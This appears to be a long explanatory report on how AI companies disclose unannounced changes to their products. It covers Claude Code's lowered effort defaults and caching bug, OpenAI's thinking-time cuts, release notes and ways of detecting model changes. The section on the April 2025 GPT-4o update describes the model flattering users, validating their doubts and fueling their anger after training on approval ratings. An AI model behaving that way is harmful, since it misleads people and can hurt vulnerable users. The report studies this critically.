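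Cherny described adaptive thinking and the lower default as February changes, but he dated the lower default March 3, which is too late to explain a drop in thinking by late February. Only adaptive thinking came early enough. Cherny said it generally worked better than fixed budgets, and the postmortem does not list it among its causes. It therefore remains unclear whether thinking became shallower with Opus 4.6, as Laurenzo's report centrally claims, or whether the stored transcripts only made it look that way.

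The day after the postmortem, Willison (2026) wrote that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems". The postmortem supports this for March and April but not for late February, because the earliest change it lists as a cause took effect on March 4.

Hiding the model's thinking was also a changed default. In a changelog entry on April 1, the day before Laurenzo filed the report, Anthropic said that Claude Code would no longer produce summaries of the thinking by default, and named the option that restores them. The setting's name contains the date February 12, but that may only be when Anthropic created the setting, so the entry was not necessarily late. Several people in the thread objected to the change because they read the thinking to spot when Claude had misunderstood them. People who suspected in March that Claude was thinking less would also have wanted to check it.

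In his reply, Cherny still defended medium effort as the best balance for most users. He said Anthropic tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf, and that ideally it would have launched Opus 4.6 at medium. He gave a number for medium effort, 85, but none for high, so readers still could not tell how large the reduction was.

### A reversal in two steps

According to the postmortem, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, but the changelog shows that the default returned to high effort that day only for Team and Enterprise customers, people paying with an API key and people using Claude through another company's cloud. Cherny had said the day before that Anthropic would test high effort for Team and Enterprise users, so this looks like the start of that plan.

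Pro and Max subscribers waited another 15 days for the default to return to high. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* reproduces the April 22 release notes, which list their default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as "now high (was medium)". Anthropic repeated this in that week's digest. Medium effort lasted 34 days for Team subscribers and up to 49 days for Max subscribers, though both plans had appeared in the same line on March 4. Max subscribers who moved to Opus 4.7 after its release on April 16 may have left medium sooner, because by the time of the postmortem that model's default was xhigh, a new level above high.

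In its April 23 postmortem, Anthropic correctly said that all users now defaulted to high or xhigh. But it also said it had resolved all three problems by April 20, two days before the Pro and Max defaults changed. A reader relying on the postmortem would get the end date wrong for these subscribers, and one relying on the March changelog entry would get the affected groups wrong. The two April entries are better than the March one because each gives the old value, the new value and the people affected.

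In its postmortem, Anthropic called the March change "the wrong tradeoff" and said that it never intentionally degrades its models. The second claim is accurate if "models" means the weights. But Anthropic knowingly chose a setting that had scored slightly lower in its own tests, in order to gain speed and reduce usage. Many users may have wanted that tradeoff. Those who didn't got worse results because of a deliberate decision, even if the underlying model was the same.

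### The caching bug

Anthropic documented the other two causes less well. Neither was a change to the default effort. The first involved what Claude retained of its own work.

While Claude works on a task, its reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, where it can later check why it made a particular edit. Anthropic keeps recent history in a cache, a temporary store, to avoid processing it again at every turn. It clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so when a user resumes an old session, Anthropic's servers have to process the whole history from scratch. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this processing by removing old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour.

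Claude Code was supposed to delete older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it did so again on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage allowances ran out unusually fast.

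Although Anthropic didn't know about the bug, it could have announced the change it intended to make, which by itself altered what Claude remembered after a break. Neither of the two changelog versions dated March 26 mentions this change. The closest entry records a better "prompt cache rate" and doesn't refer to reasoning. One of those versions also began suggesting that people returning after 75 minutes or more clear the conversation, to avoid the cost of caching it again. Anthropic thus documented the visible part of its work on idle sessions but not the part that changed Claude's memory. Users who knew about the deletions would have had a good first guess at why Claude had become forgetful.

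The April 10 fix is missing from the changelog too, although the entry for that version lists dozens of other fixes. One of them is for a different fault, in which large sessions lost context when users resumed them. Someone looking for an explanation of Claude's forgetfulness could easily have mistaken that for the answer. The postmortem, published four weeks after the change, appears to be the first public record of what had happened.

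Anthropic says the change that introduced the bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by its own staff. It says an internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how thinking was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, which may be why Cherny did not mention the bug on April 6, when it had been live for eleven days. Anthropic later used two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

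### The 25-word limit

The last of the three causes was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more of the customer's allowance. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline.

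During the investigation that led to the postmortem, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each removal on a wider set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3 percent lower with the length limit. Anthropic removed that line on April 20.

The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say how many others it ran or specify whether 3 percent means percentage points. It also says that the line reduced code quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. The line was in force for only four days, so it can't account for anything users noticed in March. Still, the case shows that one sentence of hidden instructions can measurably affect the quality of a model's code, and that several weeks of testing can miss the effect. The line also applied to users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6,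 although Anthropic had written it to address a habit of Opus 4.7.

The changelog entries for April 16 don't mention the limit, although Anthropic had recorded other changes to the model's instructions earlier that month. On April 10 it recorded that Claude now wrote fuller summaries in a display mode where users see only its final message, because it "knows" that they do. Three days later it described new wording in a prompt about shortened tool output. It's less clear whether Anthropic recorded the limit's removal. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an independent site in Japanese that summarizes each release, lists no prompt change among its highlights for April 20, but a summary could easily leave out one line.

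### Why the three causes were hard to separate

Between March 4 and March 26, the lower default was the only one of the three changes in force. After that, the same complaint could have different causes. On April 8, for example, an Enterprise developer was back on high effort but could still run into the caching bug after leaving a session idle over lunch, while a Max subscriber who never left a session idle would have been affected only by medium effort. The combined effect looked to Anthropic like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company says it started investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

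On the day Cherny replied, one user in the Hacker News thread correctly suspected that something besides the medium default was involved. Users could look up only one of the three changes, the one Anthropic had meant them to notice. A complete changelog would have given them dates to check their suspicions against.

None of the three changes affected developers who called Anthropic's models directly. Claude Code sets the effort level, supplies the system prompt and manages the history before it sends a request, so the same model behaved as before in programs that didn't use Anthropic's tools. The changes also affected Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

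Most of the remedies in the postmortem concern testing. Anthropic promised to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, to restrict model-specific instructions to the model they are meant for, and to introduce more gradually any change that might make Claude less capable. It also said more of its staff would use the public version. On disclosure, it had opened an account on X to explain product decisions and promised to post the same explanations on GitHub. It did not promise to list every changed default or system prompt line in the changelog.

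### ChatGPT in January and February

OpenAI's record is much shorter. Since September 2025, ChatGPT users had been able to choose how long a reasoning model should think. OpenAI's February 4 note describes what happened to three of these thinking-time levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

| Level | January 10 | February 3 | February 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lowered on purpose | No change reported | No change reported |
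| Standard (default) | Lowered on purpose | Lowered again on purpose | No change reported |
| Extended | Lowered by mistake | No change reported | Restored |

The mistake affected people who had followed OpenAI's advice for getting more thinking and switched from the default to Extended. For 25 days they got less than they had chosen. A Standard user who noticed thinner answers in January and switched to Extended would have found that setting reduced too. Claude Code users could avoid the lower default by choosing high themselves, because Anthropic's March change was to which level was the default, and Cherny said a user's choice of high carried over between sessions. ChatGPT users couldn't avoid the reduction by choosing a particular level, because OpenAI had changed what the levels delivered.

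OpenAI attributes the January cut to a preference for faster responses and the February cut to testing, but it gives no data on either. It may have inferred the preference from the number of people who stayed on Standard, which would be as ambiguous as Anthropic's finding that most users kept medium. An experiment comparing people's reactions to shorter and longer answers would be better evidence. OpenAI also doesn't say in the note how the shorter thinking affected the quality of answers, while Anthropic at least conceded a slight loss in its tests.

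OpenAI says in its note that it changed Extended "unintentionally", but doesn't explain how the error happened, how many people it affected or how the company discovered it. Nor does it mention complaints. Restoring the setting is consistent with a mistake, but OpenAI would also have restored it after a deliberate cut that it came to regret. Anthropic's claim about its caching bug is easier to believe because Anthropic described the fault, named the version that fixed it and explained symptoms that users had already reported.

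All three dated paragraphs appear under one heading for February 4. The January 10 paragraph can't have been published in its present form on January 10, because in it OpenAI says it has "now fixed" the Extended setting. OpenAI may have published a shorter version earlier, or mentioned the cut elsewhere. But in August 2026 the page had no separate entry for January 10, though it did have entries for January 22, on GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, and January 29, on the retirement of older models. So OpenAI was updating the page while ChatGPT's thinking time was lower, but the surviving evidence suggests it didn't mention the cut there until February 4, when it also had a mistake to correct.

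OpenAI says it makes such adjustments periodically, but this note is the only one about an adjustment to thinking time among the page's entries from May 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI may have made no others in that period, recorded others in its separate notes for ChatGPT, or made others without recording them.

### What each record can establish

A subscriber might want to find out what setting produced a disappointing answer. In Claude Code, a Max subscriber who used Opus 4.6 can find out when the default fell, when it rose again and what the two levels were. A Pro subscriber can find out when the lower default ended, but the changelog doesn't show when it began. In ChatGPT, people who used Standard know the dates of two cuts but not how large they were. People who used Extended know when OpenAI lowered the setting and when it restored it, but they have only the company's word that the reduction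 was an accident.

Anthropic has since made some of these questions easier to answer. When it launched Opus 4.8 later in the year, it added an effort control to its claude.ai chatbot and to Cowork on every plan, including Pro, which had lacked one in Cowork. It also announced that the model defaulted to high effort. In mid-July, according to a later copy of the changelog, Anthropic (2026) began recording the effort level beside each of Claude's messages in session transcripts. With those records, an analysis like Laurenzo's could separate the effect of a changed setting from that of a changed model.

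Anthropic now also includes the default in each model's published specifications. The comparison table in its *Claude Opus 5* lists the default effort as medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Opus 5. The table would have helped Claude Code users less in March, because it gives one default per model, while Claude Code set its own default and restored the earlier one on different days for different plans.

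## Can a company describe how a retrained model behaves differently?

On August 12, 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and jokingly began the release note with "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It then explained that it would like to tell users exactly how the new answers differed, but that measuring and communicating changes in a model's behavior was still a research problem. It could report little beyond the fact that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version.

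If a company can't describe how retraining changed a model's behavior, a note with little detail may be honest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have used this excuse for the reasoning settings they lowered in 2026.

### Why retraining has no old and new value

When a company changes a setting, its release note can give the old and new values. Retraining a model changes its weights, but there are far too many to list, and nobody could work out from such a list how the model's answers will change.

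OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a ChatGPT model. The company starts with a pre-trained model and trains it on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behavior.

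All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so a rating on one prompt also affects answers to others. Training depends on this, since nobody could rate an answer to every possible question. But an adjustment meant for one kind of conversation can also change another kind, and the company finds out only if it tests for that.

OpenAI also tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into a single model and then evaluates the result. Adjustments that seem harmless in separate tests can cause problems together, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reward signals score a plain answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two adjustments each add 1.2 points to the flattering answer. Either adjustment alone leaves the plain answer ahead by 0.8 points, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.4, so training pushes the model toward flattery.

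A company can't list every effect of retraining, but it can list what went into the retraining, because its own staff chose it. The same is true of a system prompt. Anthropic could have published the line that limited the length of Claude's messages, even though its early tests hadn't detected that the line reduced code quality.

The 2024 explanation excuses OpenAI for not listing the effects of retraining. OpenAI also said little about what went into the model, writing only that it was constantly adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying'* (2025) adds that the company described its updates as an "artisanal, multi-person effort" rather than a clean industrial process. That may make the data and methods tedious to document, but somebody still has to know which ones were used.

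### The GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025

OpenAI rolled out another GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025. In a release note dated April 25, OpenAI wrote that it had improved when the model saves memories and how well it solves STEM problems. It said it had also made "subtle changes" to the way the model responds, so that it was more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes.

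Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. By Saturday, The Decoder was reporting that he had also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and had promised a fix. Users complained that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later described the problem as sycophancy, saying that the model had tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

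According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained to earn their approval can learn to agree too readily. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was common.

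OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or say whether it had retrained the model without each ingredient in turn, which would be the most direct way to find the cause.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those for behavior. These evaluations run a model on prepared sets of prompts before release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who try each new model by hand in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said its behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

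The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of rating. If flattery earned more approval, it would have looked like an improvement in the test results.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the model because the users in the test had liked it, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call". After monitoring the model for two days, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A release note dated April 29 recorded the reversal and attributed it to overly agreeable responses. The model release notes have no entry for Sunday's prompt change.

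### What employees told the New York Times

Seven months after the update, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a fuller account of the decision. The article, first published in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

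The two accounts agree on the outline. Engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful, and one known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't mention that users came back to HH more often.

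The two accounts differ more on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

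Both accounts could be true. The team may have discussed flattery on Slack without raising it formally in the launch review, and OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The article mentions the Slack channel before the launch decision but gives no date for the channel. The difference matters for the release note because a complaint about extravagant praise would have told people what to watch for, which is hard to do with only a feeling that something is slightly off.

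The article also gives a simpler cause than OpenAI, which blamed a combination of changes. According to the article, teams at OpenAI found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI restored a version from late March, which employees called GG. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described on X as too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to it anyway because an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

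OpenAI didn't warn users that GG also tended to flatter, either in its release note of April 29 or in its longer account of May 2, in which it described the restored version as giving "more balanced responses". GG was more balanced than HH, but the warning would have required no new research, because Altman had already said publicly that GG tended to flatter. The 2024 excuse therefore doesn't apply to this omission.

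The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. The article doesn't attribute these cases to a single version, and a line in the release notes might not have reached any of them. But the article shows that a change in a chatbot's manner can matter as much as a change in its accuracy.

### What OpenAI could have written in April

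The table separates what OpenAI knew on April 25 from what it could only have learned later.

| Possible statement | Could OpenAI have written it on April 25? | Was it in the note? |
|---|---|---|
| We meant to improve memory, problem solving and the flow of conversation | Yes | Yes |
| We now also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Yes | No |
| Users in a small test liked this version | Yes | No |
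| Some of our expert testers think it feels slightly off | Yes | No |
| We have not tested this version for sycophancy | Yes, if staff had noticed the gap | No |
| This version will validate doubts and fuel anger | Probably not | No |
| The combined changes weakened our main safeguard against flattery | No | No |

OpenAI published most of the missing information a week later, so commercial secrecy was probably not the obstacle. The company said it hadn't proactively announced the update because it had expected the changes to be "fairly subtle", and it conceded that the release note hadn't contained enough information.

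The testers' doubts are the hardest case for disclosure. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, but it doesn't say how often testers had disliked a version that turned out to be fine. If testers had doubts about every version and OpenAI had reported them each time, readers would soon have learned to ignore them. OpenAI could have avoided this by reporting the specific complaint instead of a general unease.

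Once Altman had agreed that the model flattered people too much, OpenAI no longer had to rely on its testers to justify a warning, but it never added one to the April 25 entry in the release notes. Anyone who checked the notes that weekend to find out why ChatGPT had started flattering them would have learned only that it was now more proactive.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about its updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not". It also promised to explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates, so that users could understand "the good and the bad". Later in the same post, it said only that it would "try" to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully affect people. In a commentary with the same title as the post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) concluded that users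 were "finally going to get release notes".

The part about limitations is easier to check. The table lists every entry in OpenAI's model release notes after May 2, 2025 that describes a change to a model already in use in ChatGPT, or to its settings or instructions. It leaves out launches, retirements, revisions of the Model Spec and changes that affect only developers. An entry counts as listing limitations if its own text describes a way in which the updated model may perform badly. The entries up to August 2026 come from OpenAI's page, and the later one from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy that runs to November 24, 2026.

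| Date | What OpenAI changed | Limitations listed? |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | GPT-4o's instructions for creating images | No |
| June 6, 2025 | o4-mini, by withdrawing a recent version | No |
| June 7, 2025 | Advanced Voice: more natural speech, translation | Yes |
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant: answers to people in distress | No |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: default personality | No |
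| February 4, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking: thinking time | No |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: tone and clarity | No |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: accuracy, search and tone | No |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teaser-style phrases | No |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: readability and pacing | No |
| October 29, 2026 | GPT-6: shorter, less flattering answers for some users | No |

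One of the eleven entries lists limitations. OpenAI titled the March 3, 2026 entry an update, but the model's name was new, so counting it as a launch would reduce the total to ten. Three of the eleven entries are about instructions or settings and, as far as OpenAI describes them, involved no retraining. Without those three, one in eight entries lists limitations.

The exception, from June 2025, is a good example of what OpenAI had promised. Under the heading "Known Limitations", OpenAI warned that the new voice might occasionally vary in tone and pitch, more noticeably with some voices than others, and that in rare cases it might hallucinate sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. OpenAI published this five weeks after making the promise, and none of the eight later entries has anything similar. The May 2026 entry warns that canvas, a writing and coding tool, will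 disappear from some models, but that is a removed feature, not a weakness in the model's answers.

The count would miss a limitation that OpenAI described in a separate post or in a system card, its public report on a model's safety testing. For example, the update described in OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated August 6, has no entry in the model release notes. The post gives the intended changes, a sample conversation and some test results, and refers readers to a system card for details of safety training and evaluations. It has no section on how the updated model might disappoint people in ordinary use. The October 16 entry on GPT-6 Pro in OpenAI's separate ChatGPT notes also lists no limitations, only three improvements.

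It is harder to check whether OpenAI now announces every subtle update, because an update it never mentioned would be missing from the notes. OpenAI has failed at least twice, when it left the 2025 o4-mini release out of the notes and when it posted the note on thinking time late.

The notes have still become more informative. In its November 5, 2024 note on GPT-4o mini, OpenAI named the plans that would get the update but didn't say what had changed. In each of the eleven later notes, OpenAI at least explained what it was trying to do. Some are quite specific. The March 16, 2026 note quotes phrases that GPT-5.3 Instant had been overusing, including "You'll never believe".

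That entry also shows that users now tend to learn about a model's weaknesses when the company announces a fix. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.3 Instant 13 days earlier as an improvement in tone, without mentioning the teasers. Similarly, GPT-6 began reaching ChatGPT users on October 7, 2026, and that day's entry doesn't mention flattery. Three weeks later, according to Releasebot's copy, OpenAI reduced "overly flattering language" for people on the Free and Go plans and those not signed in. On Plus and Pro, the update applied only to the fallback model.

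OpenAI may have discovered both habits only after launch, in which case it had nothing to disclose earlier. That excuse is weaker for flattery than it was in April 2025, because OpenAI said after the GPT-4o rollback that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. If it did, it should have had scores for GPT-6 from before and after the October change, but the entry doesn't include them.

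### Can software write the description?

Since 2024, researchers have made progress on the problem OpenAI described. Their methods, which they call model diffing, compare two models and describe the differences in words. This is more ambitious than detecting that a model has changed.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. Both give the two models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. In the simpler method, a third language model notes how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar observations, and the third model turns each group into a general statement such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method passes the answers through a model fitted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that picks out recognizable features in the model's internal activity. The method then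 looks for features that appear more often with one set of answers.

The researchers then tested each statement on 500 new prompts. A judge, also a language model, decided whether the behavior appeared and which of the two answers showed it more strongly. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions among the prompts where the behavior appeared, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

For models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to behave differently, average accuracy was above 87 percent. In a more realistic test, which compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, the simpler method averaged 63 percent and the autoencoder method 72 percent. That is better than guessing but too unreliable to publish unchecked. Some individual statements were much more accurate. The claim that the preview used more tables was 96.5 percent accurate, and a direct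 count confirmed it, finding tables in 0.7 percent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 percent of the preview's. Equations written in LaTeX, a mathematical notation, rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. Kempf and colleagues describe these differences as previously undocumented, though a release note could easily include either figure.

Researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman, but both methods missed this behavior because it rarely showed in the model's answers to the test prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to make the assumption, and even on those, both the original and the altered model made it in fewer than 7 percent of answers. The methods did find that the altered model gave shorter and less detailed answers, a real side effect but not the intended change. A company that relied on such a comparison could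 publish an accurate note and still omit the most important difference.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, put more effort into avoiding false alarms. Their software groups prompts by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference between the two models. Another language model then scores new answers against that description without being told which model wrote them. The software discards descriptions whose scores don't differ significantly between the two models, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

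To check the method, the researchers instructed a copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, and repeated the test four times for each persona. The software identified the planted persona in every run, though on average only 65 percent of the prompt groups revealed it. When the judge scored one answer from each model, the scores put the answers in the right order about 94 percent of the time.

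Real changes were harder to describe. When Pope and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a version that had learned from another model's reasoning, the equivalent figure was between 70 and 74 percent. For a narrower change, which edited particular facts in a model, the figure was 63 percent on one set of prompts, and only about 41 of the 135 proposed descriptions passed the statistical test.

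*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) tested descriptions of how two models differ by whether they help someone predict what a model will do. A language model read a description, saw the first model's output and tried to predict the second's. The models being compared were small classifiers, not chatbots. The predictions were right up to 80 percent of the time, but the pairs behind that figure already agreed in 75 to 80 percent of cases, so copying the first model's output would have done about as well. In the cases where the two models disagreed, which are a better test, the best-performing language model predicted correctly 64 percent of the time on one dataset. Release notes could be judged the same way, by whether they help a reader predict where the new model will answer differently.

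Companies have an advantage over most outside researchers because they can see the probabilities their models assign to each possible next token, or piece of text. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses these probabilities to find tokens that became more likely after fine-tuning, and reports that those tokens can reveal what a model was trained to do even when it is processing unrelated text. Kempf and colleagues tried a related technique with the limited probabilities available to outsiders and found mostly formatting differences.

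None of these studies tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Users noticed its flattery in ordinary conversations within a day, so a comparison on ordinary prompts would have been more likely to reveal it than to reveal Gemma's hidden assumption. Comparing single answers would be less likely to show how the model treated an angry or vulnerable person over a long conversation.

### What a release note can report now

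A company can describe how a retrained model behaves differently without waiting for these methods to improve. OpenAI has published most of the useful kinds of information, though never all together.

Companies routinely state the changes they intended. They report differences in test results less often, but OpenAI included some in its August 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test with financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing a factual error were about 68 percent less common with the updated Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The figure would be more useful with the actual error rates and the number of questions. The comparison is also with a different model, not the earlier Sol, so existing Sol users can't tell how much the update improved it.

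OpenAI has also reported its testers' impressions when they were favorable. In its release note of March 27, 2025, which apparently describes the version employees called GG, OpenAI wrote that early testers thought the model better understood the intent behind their prompts, and added that it was curious whether users would agree. A month later, some testers had doubts, but OpenAI didn't mention those doubts in its release note.

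Disclosing known unknowns takes more initiative, because someone first has to notice what the company hasn't tested. OpenAI could check whether its launch evaluations measure each behavior that the Model Spec discourages, then list the important unmeasured ones in the release note. In April 2025, that list would have included sycophancy.

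## Can outsiders detect a change that was not announced?

Outsiders can detect many unannounced changes at an endpoint, the address a developer's program uses to call a model. The cheapest test costs cents a year. Consumer products are much harder to check. Endpoint tests run in early 2026 would not have revealed the lower reasoning defaults in ChatGPT and Claude Code, because OpenAI and Anthropic made those changes in their own products.

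### Why complaints are weak evidence

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer today and a poor one tomorrow. Suppose a programmer gives a model 20 tasks a week and it solves 60 percent of them on average. In about 96 percent of weeks it will solve between 8 and 16 of them. A week with 9 successes after a week with 15 would feel like a decline, even if the model had not changed. The tasks change too, because software projects grow and people try harder problems as they learn what a model can do.

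Users' expectations also rise. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can say that both are bad. They kept only votes on fixed model versions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1 percent. In the 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters, tracked by network address, became harsher over time, so the arrival of new voters doesn't explain the trend.

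Voters' preferences between the two models were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Comparing saved answers with new ones to the same questions, ideally without knowing which are which, is therefore a better way to check a suspected decline than relying on memory.

Some users are always complaining about quality, so a few complaints on a given day are weak evidence of a change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of a large ChatGPT forum, found that users described a recent drop in quality in 3.9 percent of posts in November 2023 and 5.0 percent late in the study period. A sudden rise in complaints about one behavior, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, is better evidence.

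### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to measure such a decline is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent.

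The study is weak evidence of silent changes because OpenAI offered developers both versions, labeled with different dates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that they were "explicitly not the same version". The results show how much two labeled versions differed. A developer who had pinned the March version could have kept using it for as long as OpenAI offered it.

Critics also disputed whether GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on the website AI Snake Oil, objected that the researchers had tested only prime numbers. According to the commentary, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in the model's usual guess looked like a loss of ability.

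The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's score still fell. But the June version called nearly every number composite, which was correct for half of them. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The study shows a large change in behavior, but not that GPT-4 had lost the ability to identify primes. That change could still have broken a program that relied on the old behavior.

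### Measuring log probabilities

To find an unannounced change, a tester has to send the same request to the same model name over a long period. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and three colleagues, does this with the shortest possible request.

Some developer interfaces return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These can reveal a change that doesn't show in the text. For example, a model might keep answering "Hello" while the probability of "Hello" falls from 61 to 50 percent.

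The test has five steps:

1. Send the letter "x" repeatedly, each time asking for one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Most providers that support this return between 5 and 20.
2. Do the same in a later period.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a response omits a token, use the lowest value in that response.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.
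5. Run a permutation test: pool the responses, shuffle them into two random groups and repeat the calculation many times.

The averaging is necessary because an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, depending partly on which other requests the server is processing. In symbols, the result of step 4 is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

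where *n* is the number of tokens and the two terms are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the first and second periods. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as *S*. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

Here is an example with invented numbers, two tokens and four responses in each period:

| Token | Average, first period | Average, second period | Absolute difference |
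|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| "Hi" | −1.20 | −0.90 | 0.30 |

The average difference, *S*, is 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. If the responses within each period are nearly identical, only the real division and the same division with the periods swapped give a difference as large as 0.25. The p-value is then 2/70, or about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With three responses in each period, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, and the same difference would not count as a detection.

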